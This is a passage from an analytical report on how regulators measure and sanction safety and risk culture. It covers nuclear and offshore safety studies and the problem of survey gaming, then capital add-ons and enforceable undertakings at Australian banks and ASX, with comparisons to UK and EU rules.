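These studies count injuries, many of them minor, but a plant with few injuries can still be at risk of a major accident. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied outcomes closer to a nuclear regulator's concerns. They collected 2,876 survey responses from 63 sites, covering 97% of US nuclear power plants. They then compared each site's average survey score with its performance in the same year and one year later. They report statistically significant correlations with several performance indicators and call the study "a critical step toward establishing" the link.

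The value of that finding depends on which indicators are involved. Some of the 11 are physical events, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and lost power production. Others are closer to opinions about culture. For example, NRC inspectors decide whether a fault reflects a wider problem with how the plant handles concerns, and the NRC counts allegations, many of them from the plant's own workers. The physical events are a harder test, since employees who complain in a survey may also complain to the NRC.

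The study is also limited by its many comparisons and small sample. It compared the overall score with 11 indicators at two dates, and about one of those 22 comparisons would look significant by chance. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to count as significant. Morrow and colleagues expected correlations between 0.20 and 0.30, so they could have missed some real links.

The earlier long-term studies they review have mixed results. In a five-year study, a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation, which influenced how safely they worked. Safer work predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate itself did not predict accidents. In a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, the correlations had the expected sign but weren't statistically significant. Climate is several causal steps away from an accident, and other factors can intervene at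 each step.

For banks, the equivalent test would compare risk culture scores with misconduct in later years. APRA instead reported a correlation between the scores and weaknesses that its supervisors already knew about. The staff may have known about them too.

### Snorre Alpha

In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre Alpha platform. Gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Helicopters took most of the staff to nearby platforms, while about 35 people stayed and eventually brought the well under control by pumping drilling mud into it.

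Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared that survey with two investigations of the accident and found that they gave opposite pictures of the platform. According to a later summary of his work by Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, the survey failed to warn of the problems that the investigators found and even suggested the opposite.

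The survey recorded employees' opinions of general statements on a five-point scale, in a year without a disaster. It could cover many people and subjects, but employees can't report a shortcut that has become an unspoken assumption. The investigators, by contrast, could compare each decision in one operation with what the procedures required. They saw far more detail, but only about the operation that failed, and they knew how it had ended. Similar decisions on other wells may have caused no trouble, in which case nobody investigated them.

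Antonsen thought it reasonable to trust the investigations more, because investigators are more thorough and the organisation badly wants to know the cause. That seems right for the facts of the blowout, but less clearly right for the culture. Norway had introduced the concept of a health, safety and environment culture into its petroleum regulations in 2001, and *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who use the concept to explain an accident may stop looking for causes too early. Broken rules are also ambiguous evidence about culture. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame the loss of control on a culture of optimising business performance, but they also report that the crew violated several safety regulations while saving the platform.

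Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a chance to repeat Antonsen's comparison. In September 2013 they surveyed a Dutch military helicopter squadron, and 31 of its 76 members replied. Each question offered five descriptions of the squadron, from an immature safety culture to a very mature one, and respondents chose the closest. Most chose a description of crews that recognised and dealt with their own limitations. The next month a crew taxiing after a training flight hit a light post with the rotor blades. The co-pilot, who was irritated, had seen the post and decided not to mention it. Nobody on board discussed how distracted they had become.

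The researchers conclude that better scores on such assessments predict worse safety. Two cases can't support this, since both were chosen because an accident had happened. Testing the conclusion would also require scores from platforms and squadrons that had no accident.

The Dutch survey also contained a warning. On one of the two questions about learning from incidents, 39% chose the worst of the five descriptions, making it the most common answer. A similar accident had happened three years earlier. Almost a third of respondents also said that crews broke rules for operational advantage. A regulator who looked only at the survey's overall impression would have missed these answers, which is another reason to look at the spread of answers and at individual questions.

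Hindsight can't explain every disagreement between methods. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that questionnaires and interviews also gave different results in a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration, and concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration put significant effort into improvements, but a year later the assessors found that these had organisational shortcomings like the ones they were meant to fix.

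### Why disasters can't settle the question

Testing whether a culture measure predicts serious accidents takes many firms or many years if such accidents are rare. Suppose a country has ten firms, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident per year. Over five years, the expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.02 × 5, or one, and there is a 36% chance of none.

Suppose the measure works very well, and the five low-scoring firms each have a 3% chance of an accident per year while the five high-scoring firms each have only a 1% chance. The first accident will still hit a high-scoring firm one time in four, and newspapers will report that the regulator had given it good marks. If the measure is worthless, the first accident will still hit a low-scoring firm half the time and seem to prove the regulator right. The regulator would need about 30 accidents to have a four-in-five chance of showing,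 at the usual standard of statistical significance, that low-scoring firms are more dangerous, which would take about 150 years at a rate of one accident every five years.

The same arithmetic applies after a regulator lifts a sanction. A firm with a 3% yearly risk of a serious accident has an 86% chance of having none in the next five years. If its changes have cut the risk to 1%, the chance is 95%. Five years without a serious accident are therefore very weak evidence that the changes worked.

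Near misses and minor failures have to stand in for disasters because they are common enough to count. The NRC uses them in this way. This assumes that small failures have some of the same causes as large ones, which is plausible for a skipped check and less so for a sprained ankle. It also assumes that the regulator hears about them. In this invented example, the number of reports moves in the wrong direction both times:

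| | Before the sanction | After a genuine repair | After staff learn to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happen | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Share that staff report | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Near misses the regulator hears about | 30 | 48 | 18 |

Judged by total reports, the repaired firm looks 60% worse and the firm whose staff report less looks 40% better. A regulator can tell them apart if it can estimate the reporting rate, which is the share of events that employees report. Some events leave a trace even if nobody reports them, such as an alarm in an automatic log. If the log contains 40 such events and employees reported 12 of them, the rate is 30%. If they report 24 of 40 the following year, the rate has doubled to 60%, and a rise in total reports is probably good news. The estimate assumes that people report logged events about as often as other events, but employees who know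 which events the system logs may take care to report those.

### What changes once money depends on the score

A firm's survey score can rise without anyone lying if managers provide a larger share of the responses. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always have a more positive view of safety culture than workers do. If 80% of a firm's managers and 60% of its workers answer favourably, the firm scores 62% when managers provide 10% of the responses and 68% when they provide 40%. Managers' share may rise this way if the firm gives them an hour to complete the survey but expects workers to do it after their shift.

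Coaching requires more effort but can look innocent. A manager might hold a briefing on "our safety achievements" the week before the survey, or remind the team that the growth cap is why there were no bonuses. Employees can infer that the manager wants favorable answers, and those who fear for their jobs may tick "agree" even if they dislike the management.

This adds to the older fear that managers will punish anyone who speaks up. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaign group, names the Millstone and Davis-Besse nuclear plants as places where workers were afraid to raise concerns and severe safety problems followed. A sanction tied to survey results could make honest employees afraid of both their managers and the regulator.

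Selective reporting is easier to document than coaching, because auditors can compare different records. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US Government Accountability Office report suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing incentives. If a whole team loses its bonus when one member reports a broken finger, that person's colleagues have a reason to discourage the report. This evidence concerns injury counts, but a sanction that depends on a culture survey would give a whole company the same incentive to underreport problems.

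Even without manipulation, a better score may not mean better behaviour. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed manufacturing employees at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. Changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in how safely people worked. This complicates a regulator's decision to lift a sanction, since the simplest test it could use is to compare scores before and after a repair.

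### Remedies and what they cost

**Unannounced sampling** makes it harder to coach people just before a survey. The regulator could send questions to 50 randomly chosen employees every month, on a date the firm doesn't know, instead of surveying everyone each spring. The regulator could learn little from one month's result, because if 60% of the sample answered favourably, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points in either direction. After a year and 600 responses, it would fall to about four points. Random sampling also prevents the firm from choosing who answers, though people can still decline. It makes the problem of small teams worse, because a sample would contain only two or three of their members.

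**Rotating the questions** stops a firm from preparing its staff for a known test and can also help the regulator detect coaching. If favourable answers to the familiar questions rise from 55% to 75%, while new questions on the same subjects get 57%, the firm has probably coached its staff. But wording affects answers, so the regulator needs to know how people would have answered the new questions at the start. It could find out by including them in the first survey for a random part of the workforce. This requires twice as many good questions, which are expensive to develop, and leaves fewer answers to each.

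**Sending raw answers straight to the regulator** prevents a firm from deleting responses, leaving out an embarrassing department or choosing which results to publish. It doesn't prevent the firm from coaching employees on how to answer. To reassure employees, a contractor could hold the names and pass on only the answers. The firm still needs the results for each sufficiently large group so that it can use the survey to make improvements.

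**Relying on records made for other purposes** avoids asking people questions they have reason not to answer candidly. But the method is slow and intrudes on employees' privacy, and the records become less useful once the firm knows what the regulator is counting. A manager who learns that inspectors count mentions of safety in emails can easily add one to every message and have awkward conversations by phone.

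Records of expensive decisions are harder to fake than survey scores. If managers postponed a profitable start-up because an operator raised a doubt, the firm lost money whatever its motive. A firm could stage such a delay on an unimportant project, so the regulator should choose which decisions to examine. If survey scores have improved but managers still never delay anything, the regulator should ask the operators why rather than average the two results.

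## Choosing the sanction: undertakings, extra capital and what they cost a firm

Once a supervisor has a finding it can defend, it still has to choose a sanction. Australian financial regulators have two main tools and often use them together. An enforceable undertaking is a set of promises that a firm makes to a regulator and that a court can enforce if the firm breaks them. A capital add-on is extra capital that a supervisor requires a financial firm to hold because of weaknesses in its management. The firm sets out in the undertaking how it will fix those weaknesses, and the add-on costs it money until it has done so. The add-on costs much less than the headline figures suggest, so people disagree about why it should work at all.

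### From offer to court order

A firm offers an undertaking and the regulator accepts it. The regulator can't formally impose one, but firms usually offer because they expect something worse otherwise. UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Behind Closed Doors* describes an undertaking as a bargain in which the regulator refrains from specified action and the other side agrees to do certain things or stop doing them.

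ANZ, a large Australian bank, gave APRA an undertaking in April 2025 about its risk culture and its handling of non-financial risks such as misconduct and failed systems. According to APRA's *List of enforceable undertakings*, the undertaking was made under section 18A of the Banking Act and has no expiry date. Some undertakings from individuals do expire. One that APRA accepted in 2011, after the investment group Trio collapsed, ran for 15 years.

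The law largely leaves the regulator and the firm to decide what an undertaking contains. Under its undertaking, ANZ must get APRA's approval for a plan that addresses the root causes of its weaknesses. It must then make the agreed repairs and reach a set of target states, which are written descriptions of how the bank should work afterwards. It must also appoint an independent reviewer, an outside firm that reports to APRA on whether the repairs have been made and work. APRA approves the scope of the review in writing.

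A firm can change or withdraw its undertaking only if the regulator consents. For example, APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking Varied* replaced a single paragraph of ANZ's undertaking with a new reporting timetable. The reviewer's first progress report covers the six months to 31 March 2026, and later ones cover three months each. ANZ must deliver each report within 20 business days of the period's end, or within 40 for the December quarter.

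The reports continue until the reviewer concludes that ANZ has finished the work, reached the target states and set up mechanisms to sustain the improvements. The reviewer therefore decides when its own paid work ends, which gives it a reason to find more problems. Like any consultant that a firm chooses, it also has a reason to please ANZ. A regulator can't assume that the two incentives cancel out.

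If the firm breaks an undertaking, the regulator can go to court. Under the usual Australian provisions, the court can order the firm to do what it promised, to hand over any financial benefit from the breach and to compensate anyone who lost money. It can also make any other order it thinks appropriate. The regulator has to prove only that the firm broke the undertaking, not that the original misconduct happened.

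The promises that are easiest to enforce are mostly mechanical. A judge can easily tell whether a report arrived within 20 business days, but it is much harder to tell whether staff now feel able to challenge their managers, and a firm that has held every workshop it promised can argue that it kept its word. A regulator that wants more than mechanical promises needs to write target states with observable results, such as how often managers delayed a launch after someone raised a concern.

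### What an undertaking lets a regulator avoid

UNSW's *Behind Closed Doors* criticises APRA's use of undertakings after the Trio collapse. They were cheaper than going to court and spared APRA from proving its case against each person to a court's standard, yet APRA could still advertise its toughness in press releases. The critique concerns individuals, but it also applies to findings about a firm's culture. If no court tests the finding, an innocent firm may sign an undertaking because that is cheaper than fighting, and a guilty one may escape a larger penalty.

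A regulator can reduce this problem by using both routes. In a case described in Mondaq's *Funds Update* (2026), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) accepted an undertaking from pension fund trustees to repay members who had invested in First Guardian, then also took the trustees to court. The trustees admitted the breaches ASIC alleged, and in August 2026 the court declared that they had broken the law. ASIC did not seek a financial penalty, partly because of the undertaking.

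That undertaking was well suited to its purpose because anyone can check whether a member received the money. A promise to repair a culture takes years to keep, and a regulator that accepts one gives up its other options at the start, when it knows least about whether the firm will succeed. It would do better to use a capital add-on, which is meant to keep a burden on the firm until the regulator knows whether the repair has worked.

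### What a capital add-on does to a bank

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly money that shareholders have paid in or left in the business as profit. If loans go bad, the capital absorbs the losses first. A bank can lend out its capital rather than holding it as cash. If it must hold more capital, it has to get more of its funding from shareholders and less from lenders.

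Supervisors set the requirement as a ratio. The top of the fraction is the best-quality capital, called Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1). The bottom is risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. International rules set the basic minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. To convert a capital charge into an equivalent amount of risk-weighted assets, a supervisor therefore divides by 8%, or multiplies by 12.5:

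A$500 million × 12.5 = A$6.25 billion

This was the size of the last charge that APRA lifted from Commonwealth Bank, in September 2022. Take a bank with CET1 of A$57.5 billion and risk-weighted assets of A$500 billion, which are round figures close to Commonwealth Bank's at the time:

| | With the charge | After its release |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital | A$57.5 billion | A$57.5 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | A$500 billion | A$493.75 billion |
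| CET1 ratio | 11.50% | 11.65% |

The ratio rises by about 0.15 percentage points, the increase Commonwealth Bank reported. The bank had the same capital as the day before and received no money from APRA, but it could now pay some of that capital out or use it to support more lending.

An add-on requires the bank to hold more capital than its stated amount. To keep its ratio at 11.5% after an A$500 million add-on, the bank has to hold about A$720 million more capital, which is 11.5% of the extra A$6.25 billion. For an A$1 billion add-on, it has to hold about A$1.44 billion more.

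### What it costs per year

The yearly cost depends on how much more shareholders expect to earn than lenders. Suppose shareholders want 10% and borrowing costs 4% after tax relief on the interest, a gap of six percentage points. Replacing A$1.44 billion of borrowing with shareholders' money then costs about A$86 million a year. For a bank that earns A$10 billion, roughly the profit of Australia's largest, this is less than 1% of profit:

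| Gap between the cost of equity and of debt | Yearly cost of a A$1 billion add-on | Share of a A$10 billion profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | A$43 million | 0.4% |
| 6 points | A$86 million | 0.9% |
| 9 points | A$129 million | 1.3% |

The real cost may be lower. More capital makes a bank safer, so shareholders and lenders may accept somewhat lower returns. A bank that already holds more capital than it needs can also meet an add-on from the surplus, so the add-on only reduces its room to grow or pay dividends.

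A board that looked only at the cost of capital would not fix the problem to remove an add-on of this size. Suppose a genuine repair costs A$600 million and takes three years. The add-on costs about A$7 million a month, so the bank would take about seven years to spend as much on it as on the repair. The bank also pays the add-on during the three years of repair, so fixing the problem is cheaper only if the bank expects the add-on to last more than about ten years otherwise. The repair figures are invented, but they would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

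### The European and British rules

Article 37 of Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, gives supervisors four grounds for imposing a capital add-on. *Statistical update CAO*, from the EU insurance authority EIOPA, lists them. Three concern risks that the normal capital calculation gets wrong. The other, Article 37(1)(c), covers an insurer whose system of governance departs significantly from the required standard.

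A capital add-on for governance deficiencies must be proportionate to the material risks they create. When deciding whether a departure from governance standards is significant, supervisors consider the probable financial loss to the insurer, the likely harm to policyholders and how long the problem will last. They must also accept that firms can organise themselves well in different ways.

Under the text EIOPA publishes, the supervisor must ensure that the insurer "makes every effort" to remedy the deficiencies. The supervisor must also review the capital add-on at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has remedied them. The directive thus treats remedying the deficiencies as a separate obligation from holding the extra capital, and does not rely on the capital requirement to bring about the remedy.

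The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can increase a bank's capital buffer if it judges the bank's risk management and governance to be significantly weak. The increase can be up to 40% of the CET1 capital that the bank needs to meet its basic requirement, and it should end once the bank has fixed the weaknesses. A panel of PRA staff reviews each decision so that supervisors treat banks consistently.

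The ceiling is high. For the bank in the earlier example, the international minimum for CET1 alone is 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, or A$22.5 billion, and 40% of that is A$9 billion, about six times the capital that a A$1 billion Australian add-on requires. At a six-point gap, a A$9 billion increase would cost A$540 million a year, and the invented A$600 million repair would be cheaper than doing nothing after about four years instead of ten. But the PRA sets its increases to cover the risks that the weaknesses pose, so it can't simply choose an amount that would make the board act.

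The PRA can also tell a bank how large the increase would be and give it time to fix the problem first. It calls this a "suspended scalar". A bank that really fixes the problem in time pays nothing for extra capital, so it has more reason to act than under an add-on that starts at once. But a bank could also avoid the increase by faking the repair, so the PRA has to check as carefully before withdrawing the threat as before lifting an increase already in force.

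The PRA reassesses buffers yearly for major banks and every two to three years for others, but can do so sooner if a bank has fixed a weakness. A new version of the policy, published in July but not yet in force (PRA, 2026), lengthens the interval for smaller banks to two to four years and leaves the governance increase unchanged. A small bank that fixes a weakness just after a review therefore has good reason to request the next one early. The EU requires a review at least once a year for insurers, which better protects them from a supervisor neglecting to remove extra capital they no longer need to hold.

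### Australia's charge on its stock exchange

ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, is not a bank and has no risk-weighted assets in the sense used above. In June 2025, after years of operational failures, ASIC appointed a panel to examine its governance, capability and risk management. The panel's interim report appeared on 15 December 2025. According to ASIC's summary (ASIC, 2025), the panel found, among other things, that ASX had a defensive culture and that its focus on short-term financial performance and shareholder returns had compromised its obligations as an operator of critical infrastructure.

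On the same day, ASX agreed to raise its net tangible assets (roughly what it owns, excluding intangibles such as software, minus what it owes) by A$150 million by 30 June 2027 (ASX, 2025). It must hold the extra capital until it completes milestones in a repair programme called Accelerate and ASIC approves a release, which can come in stages. ASX already met all its capital requirements, and the stated reason for the new requirement was its "elevated risk profile".

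ASX made its commitments in a letter, according to ASIC's *Market licensees and clearing and settlement facility licensees assessment report* (2026). A letter is quicker to agree than an undertaking, but unless the letter amounts to an undertaking, ASIC can't go to court just because ASX has broken a promise in it. ASIC would presumably have to use its powers over ASX's licences, which are hard to use against a company that the whole market depends on.

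The three designs differ most in how they set the amount and decide when it ends:

| | EU insurers | UK banks | ASX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Proportionate to the risks from the deficiencies | Up to 40% of the CET1 needed for the basic requirement | A$150 million |
| Review | At least yearly | Yearly for major banks, less often for others | As ASX completes milestones |
| Ends when | The insurer has remedied the deficiencies | The bank has remedied the weaknesses | ASIC is satisfied and approves release |

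The wording in the last row would matter in a dispute. Under the EU's version, an insurer can argue that the supervisor must remove the add-on because the insurer has in fact remedied the deficiencies. ASX, however, has to satisfy ASIC. South Africa's rule for insurers, reproduced in Acts Online's *Insurance Act, 2017 (Act No. 18 of 2017)* (2017), is otherwise similar to the EU's but also depends on whether the supervisor "is satisfied". A firm that has to satisfy its supervisor would probably need to show that the supervisor's doubts were unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it had finished the work.

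Culture is hard to observe, so there is a good case for leaving the judgement to the supervisor, provided that both sides have written down beforehand what the firm has to achieve. ASX and its regulators did this only in 2026, so for the first months of the charge ASX did not know exactly what was required of it. ASX's *2026 Full-Year Results Presentation and Speaking Notes* (2026) reports that it has agreed target states with ASIC and the Reserve Bank of Australia, and that the consultancy Promontory will independently check its progress.

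### What the ASX charge has cost so far

By the end of June 2026, a third of the way through the period, ASX had accumulated about 11% of the A$150 million and still needed A$132.9 million, because one-off losses of A$51.5 million had reduced its profit. But The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages* (2026) reports that by October some investors considered ASX ahead of schedule and wanted a larger dividend. The June figure alone doesn't support their view, though ASX may have caught up since then, or they may have been counting on future profits.

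At the same six-point gap, an extra A$150 million in capital costs ASX about A$9 million a year. That is 1.7% of its underlying profit of A$536.4 million (ASX, 2026). ASX spent more than three times as much, A$30.8 million, on responding to the inquiry in the year to June.

Shareholders noticed the dividend cut more. ASX lowered its payout from 85% to 75% of underlying profit, which keeps about A$54 million of this year's profit in the company. The money still belongs to the shareholders, but they can't spend it. This burden suited ASX because its panel had found too much concern with shareholder returns. A dividend cut would have little effect on a fast-growing company that pays no dividends and can raise billions from investors whenever it likes.

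### If capital repairs nothing, why might an add-on work?

Extra capital absorbs a bank's losses, but it doesn't make managers listen to bad news or otherwise fix a bad culture. ANZ had carried a capital add-on for about six years when APRA raised it to A$1 billion in 2025. At the time, APRA's chair called the bank "financially sound with robust levels of capital", in remarks quoted in Starling Insights' *APRA increases ANZ capital add-on to $1 bn*. He also described its problems as "persistent and prevalent across the bank".

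A capital add-on can serve its formal purpose without changing a firm's behaviour. British and European rules size it to the risks that a weakness creates, so it succeeds if it covers the resulting losses. That is a reasonable purpose for a bank, whose failures mostly cause financial losses. It is much less useful against an accident that kills people or spreads beyond the firm, because extra capital can at most help to pay for the damage. A supervisor that wants the culture to change has to rely on something other than the capital itself.

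Defenders of add-ons can point to publicity, board attention and executive pay. The ASX case provides some evidence on each, but it is mixed.

ASX's shares fell 6% on the day of the announcement (The Motley Fool, *ASX Ltd shares drop 6% on $150m capital charge*, 2025). If investors valued the company at 15 times its yearly profit of around A$510 million, they lost about A$460 million, roughly three times the charge and 50 times the charge's yearly cost. But the panel's harsh report came out the same day, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the charge. The rating agency S&P later downgraded ASX and named the inquiry's findings on governance and risk management as a contributing factor. This suggests that a critical report can hurt a firm even without a capital charge, and that a regulator that wanted only publicity could just publish its findings.

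It is easier to credit the charge with getting the board's attention, because the charge forces ASX to explain itself every time it sets a dividend. At the annual meeting in October 2026, the chair had to defend the lower payout. But the investors pressing him wanted a larger dividend, and The Straits Times mentions none who asked for a faster repair. Shareholders who dislike a capital charge may push for better management, but they may equally push the board to satisfy the regulator as cheaply as possible.

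Pay influences behaviour most directly. ASX included delivery of its commitments in executives' scorecards, according to FX News Group's *ASX confirms submission of Commitments Plan to ASIC*. This gives executives a personal reason to finish the work, but a scorecard that counts completed actions rewards the quick and visible parts of a repair. A capital add-on can also reduce bonuses that depend on return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' money, because it raises the equity figure. When ASX accepted its add-on, it cut its published return target by half a percentage point. A board could easily cancel the effect on bonuses by making the same cut to the target in its bonus scheme.

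Comparing British and Australian banks would test these explanations more cleanly. The PRA doesn't normally announce the buffer it sets for an individual bank, so raising it over weak governance works mainly through the cost of the extra capital and through private discussions with the board. If banks fixed their governance as fast under unannounced British increases as under announced Australian add-ons of similar size, publicity would not explain much. The PRA could make this comparison from its own files.

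A supervisor that relies on publicity should plan for it to fade, because a capital add-on is in the news for a day or two and the repair takes years. If the regulator releases the add-on in stages, it must report publicly on the firm's progress each time. APRA did this with Commonwealth Bank, halving the bank's A$1 billion add-on in November 2020 and keeping the rest for almost two more years. A refusal to release the next stage would probably embarrass a board more than the yearly cost of the capital would.

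## From diagnosis to release at three Australian banks

APRA has combined a capital add-on with an enforceable undertaking at three of Australia's largest banks. Commonwealth Bank took more than four years to satisfy the regulator and Westpac took more than five, and they no longer carry the add-on. ANZ is still at an early stage, but its published documents show each step of the procedure, from identifying the problems to proving that the bank has fixed them.

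### Finding the causes at ANZ

The undertaking that ANZ gave in April 2025 required it to begin with a root-cause analysis, an investigation of why similar failures keep happening. ANZ hired the consultancy McKinsey, according to Capital Brief's *ANZ’s ‘complacency’ and ‘reluctance to challenge’ raised by McKinsey’s review*. Between April and July, McKinsey examined evidence from every division of the bank going back to 2018. Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026), the first progress report by the bank's independent reviewer, lists the six causes that McKinsey found:

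- Staff were reluctant to challenge each other, and the bank could be complacent, insular and slow to act until something went wrong.
- Staff and leaders needed better basic skills in managing non-financial risk, and the bank applied rewards and penalties inconsistently.
- Divisions thought in isolation, so nobody clearly answered for a process from beginning to end.
- Committees got too little insight into problems, which a "good news culture" made worse.
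- Divisions applied the same policies differently, often because staff saw them as complicated and remote from the business.
- Project teams made narrow, "mechanical" improvements that did not last.

ANZ had known some of this since 2018, when APRA asked large financial firms to check themselves for the weaknesses that an inquiry had just found at Commonwealth Bank. ANZ's chairman, David Gonski, quoted in Banking Day's *Gonski dodges on ANZ self-assessment*, said staff were loyal to their own teams, often at the expense of the wider bank, and focused on short-term fixes. Seven years later McKinsey described much the same problems.

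The bank had responded to its findings by running a repair programme for several years. APRA (2025) acknowledged that the programme had given the whole bank a framework, a system and an operating model for non-financial risk. But APRA judged that completing it would not solve the wider problem, and criticised ANZ for poorly understanding the root causes. If a bank doesn't understand why its staff prefer short-term fixes, it can easily respond with another short-term fix.

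McKinsey may not have gone much deeper. Reluctance to challenge is a habit that people must have learned from something. In Schein's terms, most of the six causes are practices an outsider could observe, and the assumptions behind them are still missing. Finding those assumptions would require asking what happened to employees who did bring bad news.

The causes also closely resemble the complacency, insularity, reactive approach to risk and excessive collegiality that the inquiry panel found at Commonwealth Bank. Large banks in one country may well share these faults, since they hire from one another. But consultants who know the earlier report may also be quicker to see the same faults again. A regulator could test this by asking the consultants what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion.

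### Turning a cause into tasks

ANZ submitted its repair plan on 30 September 2025, according to ANZ (2025), and APRA approved it on 7 November. The plan has seven workstreams, which roughly follow the root causes. They contain 32 deliverables, which are divided into 151 activities. Each workstream and deliverable has its own target state.

Every activity belongs to one of three stages. Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2025), an earlier report on whether the plan was adequate, explains what the reviewer looks for at each stage:

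| Stage | What ANZ does | What the reviewer looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Develops a new practice | Documents and plans, and whether the design is a sound basis for reaching the target state |
| Implement | Tries the practice out and puts it into operation across the bank | Documents, interviews, demonstrations and feedback from the people who use it |
| Embed | Makes the practice part of everyday decisions | Whether it works, and whether it has affected risk culture, controls and business decisions |

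When ANZ believes it has completed an activity, it sends the reviewer a "closure pack" of evidence. It has one month to do this for a design activity and two for the others. Promontory then checks the evidence against the activity's closure criteria, and can ask for more documents, interviews or data to test.

The first activity to pass, 7.1, addressed the isolation between divisions. Banks divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The people who run the business manage the risks they take, separate risk and compliance functions challenge them, and internal auditors check both. McKinsey had found that ANZ's divisions applied this model differently. The closure criteria for 7.1 required a high-level design for the risk teams in the first two lines and an assessment of how many people these teams would need immediately.

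ANZ met the criteria by creating separate central functions for operational risk and for compliance, and a senior risk job in each division. Risk and compliance staff in the divisions now report to the central functions, though they keep a link to their division's chief risk officer. This could matter a great deal, because staff can more easily challenge a division's managers if those managers aren't their only bosses. The criteria didn't cover whether anyone had challenged them, which is reasonable at the design stage. But APRA (2018) wrote that Commonwealth Bank's risk framework had "worked better on paper than in practice", so the criteria for later stages have to cover behaviour.

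### What the count of finished tasks leaves out

By 31 March 2026 ANZ had sent Promontory two closure packs, and Promontory had assessed one activity as complete. The plan had scheduled only two of its 151 activities by then, so the low count does not by itself show slow progress. The count can also overstate progress. The plan has 58 design activities, most of which ANZ aimed to finish by the end of September 2026. Once ANZ has finished all 58, it can truthfully report that 38% of the plan is complete, even if it has not yet put any of the designs into use.

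Counting activities also ignores how they depend on each other. During the six months that Promontory reviewed, ANZ identified about 122 new links between activities, bringing the total to about 223, but Promontory still found some missing. For example, putting the revised three-lines model into operation relied on another activity to move work between teams, but nobody had recorded the link. A reviewer who assessed each activity separately could pass both without noticing that the new teams lacked the work they were supposed to do.

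At the end of February, ANZ rated 15 deliverables green, 15 amber and two red. Each workstream takes the colour of its worst deliverable, so strong deliverables can't offset a weak one. The programme as a whole was amber, and its staffing was red because ANZ was struggling to hire specialists quickly enough. These are the bank's own ratings, however.

The count matters more because progress and outcomes under the plan are part of ANZ's group scorecard, which influences the bonus pool for all employees. Promontory noticed that the programme's committees strongly emphasised meeting planned dates, and warned the bank not to sacrifice quality to meet them. One root cause of ANZ's problems was "mechanical" project work, and the bank's own review of its past efforts found a "tick-box" compliance culture. There is an obvious danger that ANZ will carry out the plan in the same mechanical way that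 helped make it necessary.

Outcome measures are supposed to prevent this by showing whether the bank works better. ANZ's plan began with more than 140 of them, but Promontory found that several measured only whether the bank had completed a process. ANZ later added measures for the programme as a whole, but in March 2026 it had still not defined some of them. The only measure for the objective "we prioritise what matters most" was whether key programmes were healthy and on schedule, which could be true even if the bank had prioritised the wrong programmes.

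It was also unclear when ANZ's work would count as finished. Promontory listed six overlapping sets of success criteria, including target states, objectives and "sustainability principles", and said that the thresholds for sufficient progress were open to interpretation. It asked for a clear "definition of done" more than a year after the undertaking and more than five months after APRA had approved the plan.

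The gap matters because the sanction can end only after three parties agree. A senior executive or the chair of a board committee must attest that ANZ has completed the work and "substantially achieved" its target states. The reviewer must conclude that ANZ has achieved them, and APRA must then be satisfied before it removes the add-on. If nobody has defined success, each can apply a different standard. ANZ will favour a low threshold after years of work, and APRA will be able to raise the threshold after every new scandal.

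Leaving some of this open at the start may make sense, because a bank learns what works by trying it. ANZ plans to review its plan about every six months. Promontory's compromise is to set targets early in the implementation stage, with yearly ranges that rise as the bank improves. But ANZ can change its plan as it goes. Its board must approve the larger changes, and APRA receives the approved ones every quarter. A regulator should require its own approval for any change that makes a target easier to reach.

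A mistake that ANZ made with the accounts of dead customers suggests what a better measure could look like. The bank had charged fees to their estates. It identified the problem in 2022, took more than a year to start on solutions, and took another year to begin its programme for affected customers, according to SBS. The committee that oversees the banking industry's code of practice publicly named ANZ for this. It had found the same problem at a second bank but did not name that one, because it had resolved the matter in a reasonable time. A closure criterion based on this difference might read:

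> In the past 12 months, for at least nine out of ten cases where customers lost money, the bank began refunds within 90 days of finding the error. The reviewer chose the cases from the bank's full log of errors.

The criterion is invented, and ANZ could argue about the 90 days. But it describes something customers would notice, and ANZ couldn't meet it by writing a new policy.

In August 2026 ANZ told investors that it was on track to deliver the plan's activities. The Straits Times' *At least 10 ANZ senior bankers in Hong Kong, Singapore and Australia* reported that the bank was also cutting about 3,500 jobs, or one in 12, and that most of those employees had left by the end of June. The cuts may remove duplication and make responsibilities clearer, but employees who wonder whether they are next have less reason to challenge a manager. Promontory had also already warned about staff tiring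 of change.

### Commonwealth Bank: finishing, then lasting

APRA announced its inquiry into Commonwealth Bank in August 2017, after a series of incidents, and appointed a panel of three outsiders. The panel reported on 1 May 2018 that the bank's continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". The same day, APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement and accepted an undertaking from the bank.

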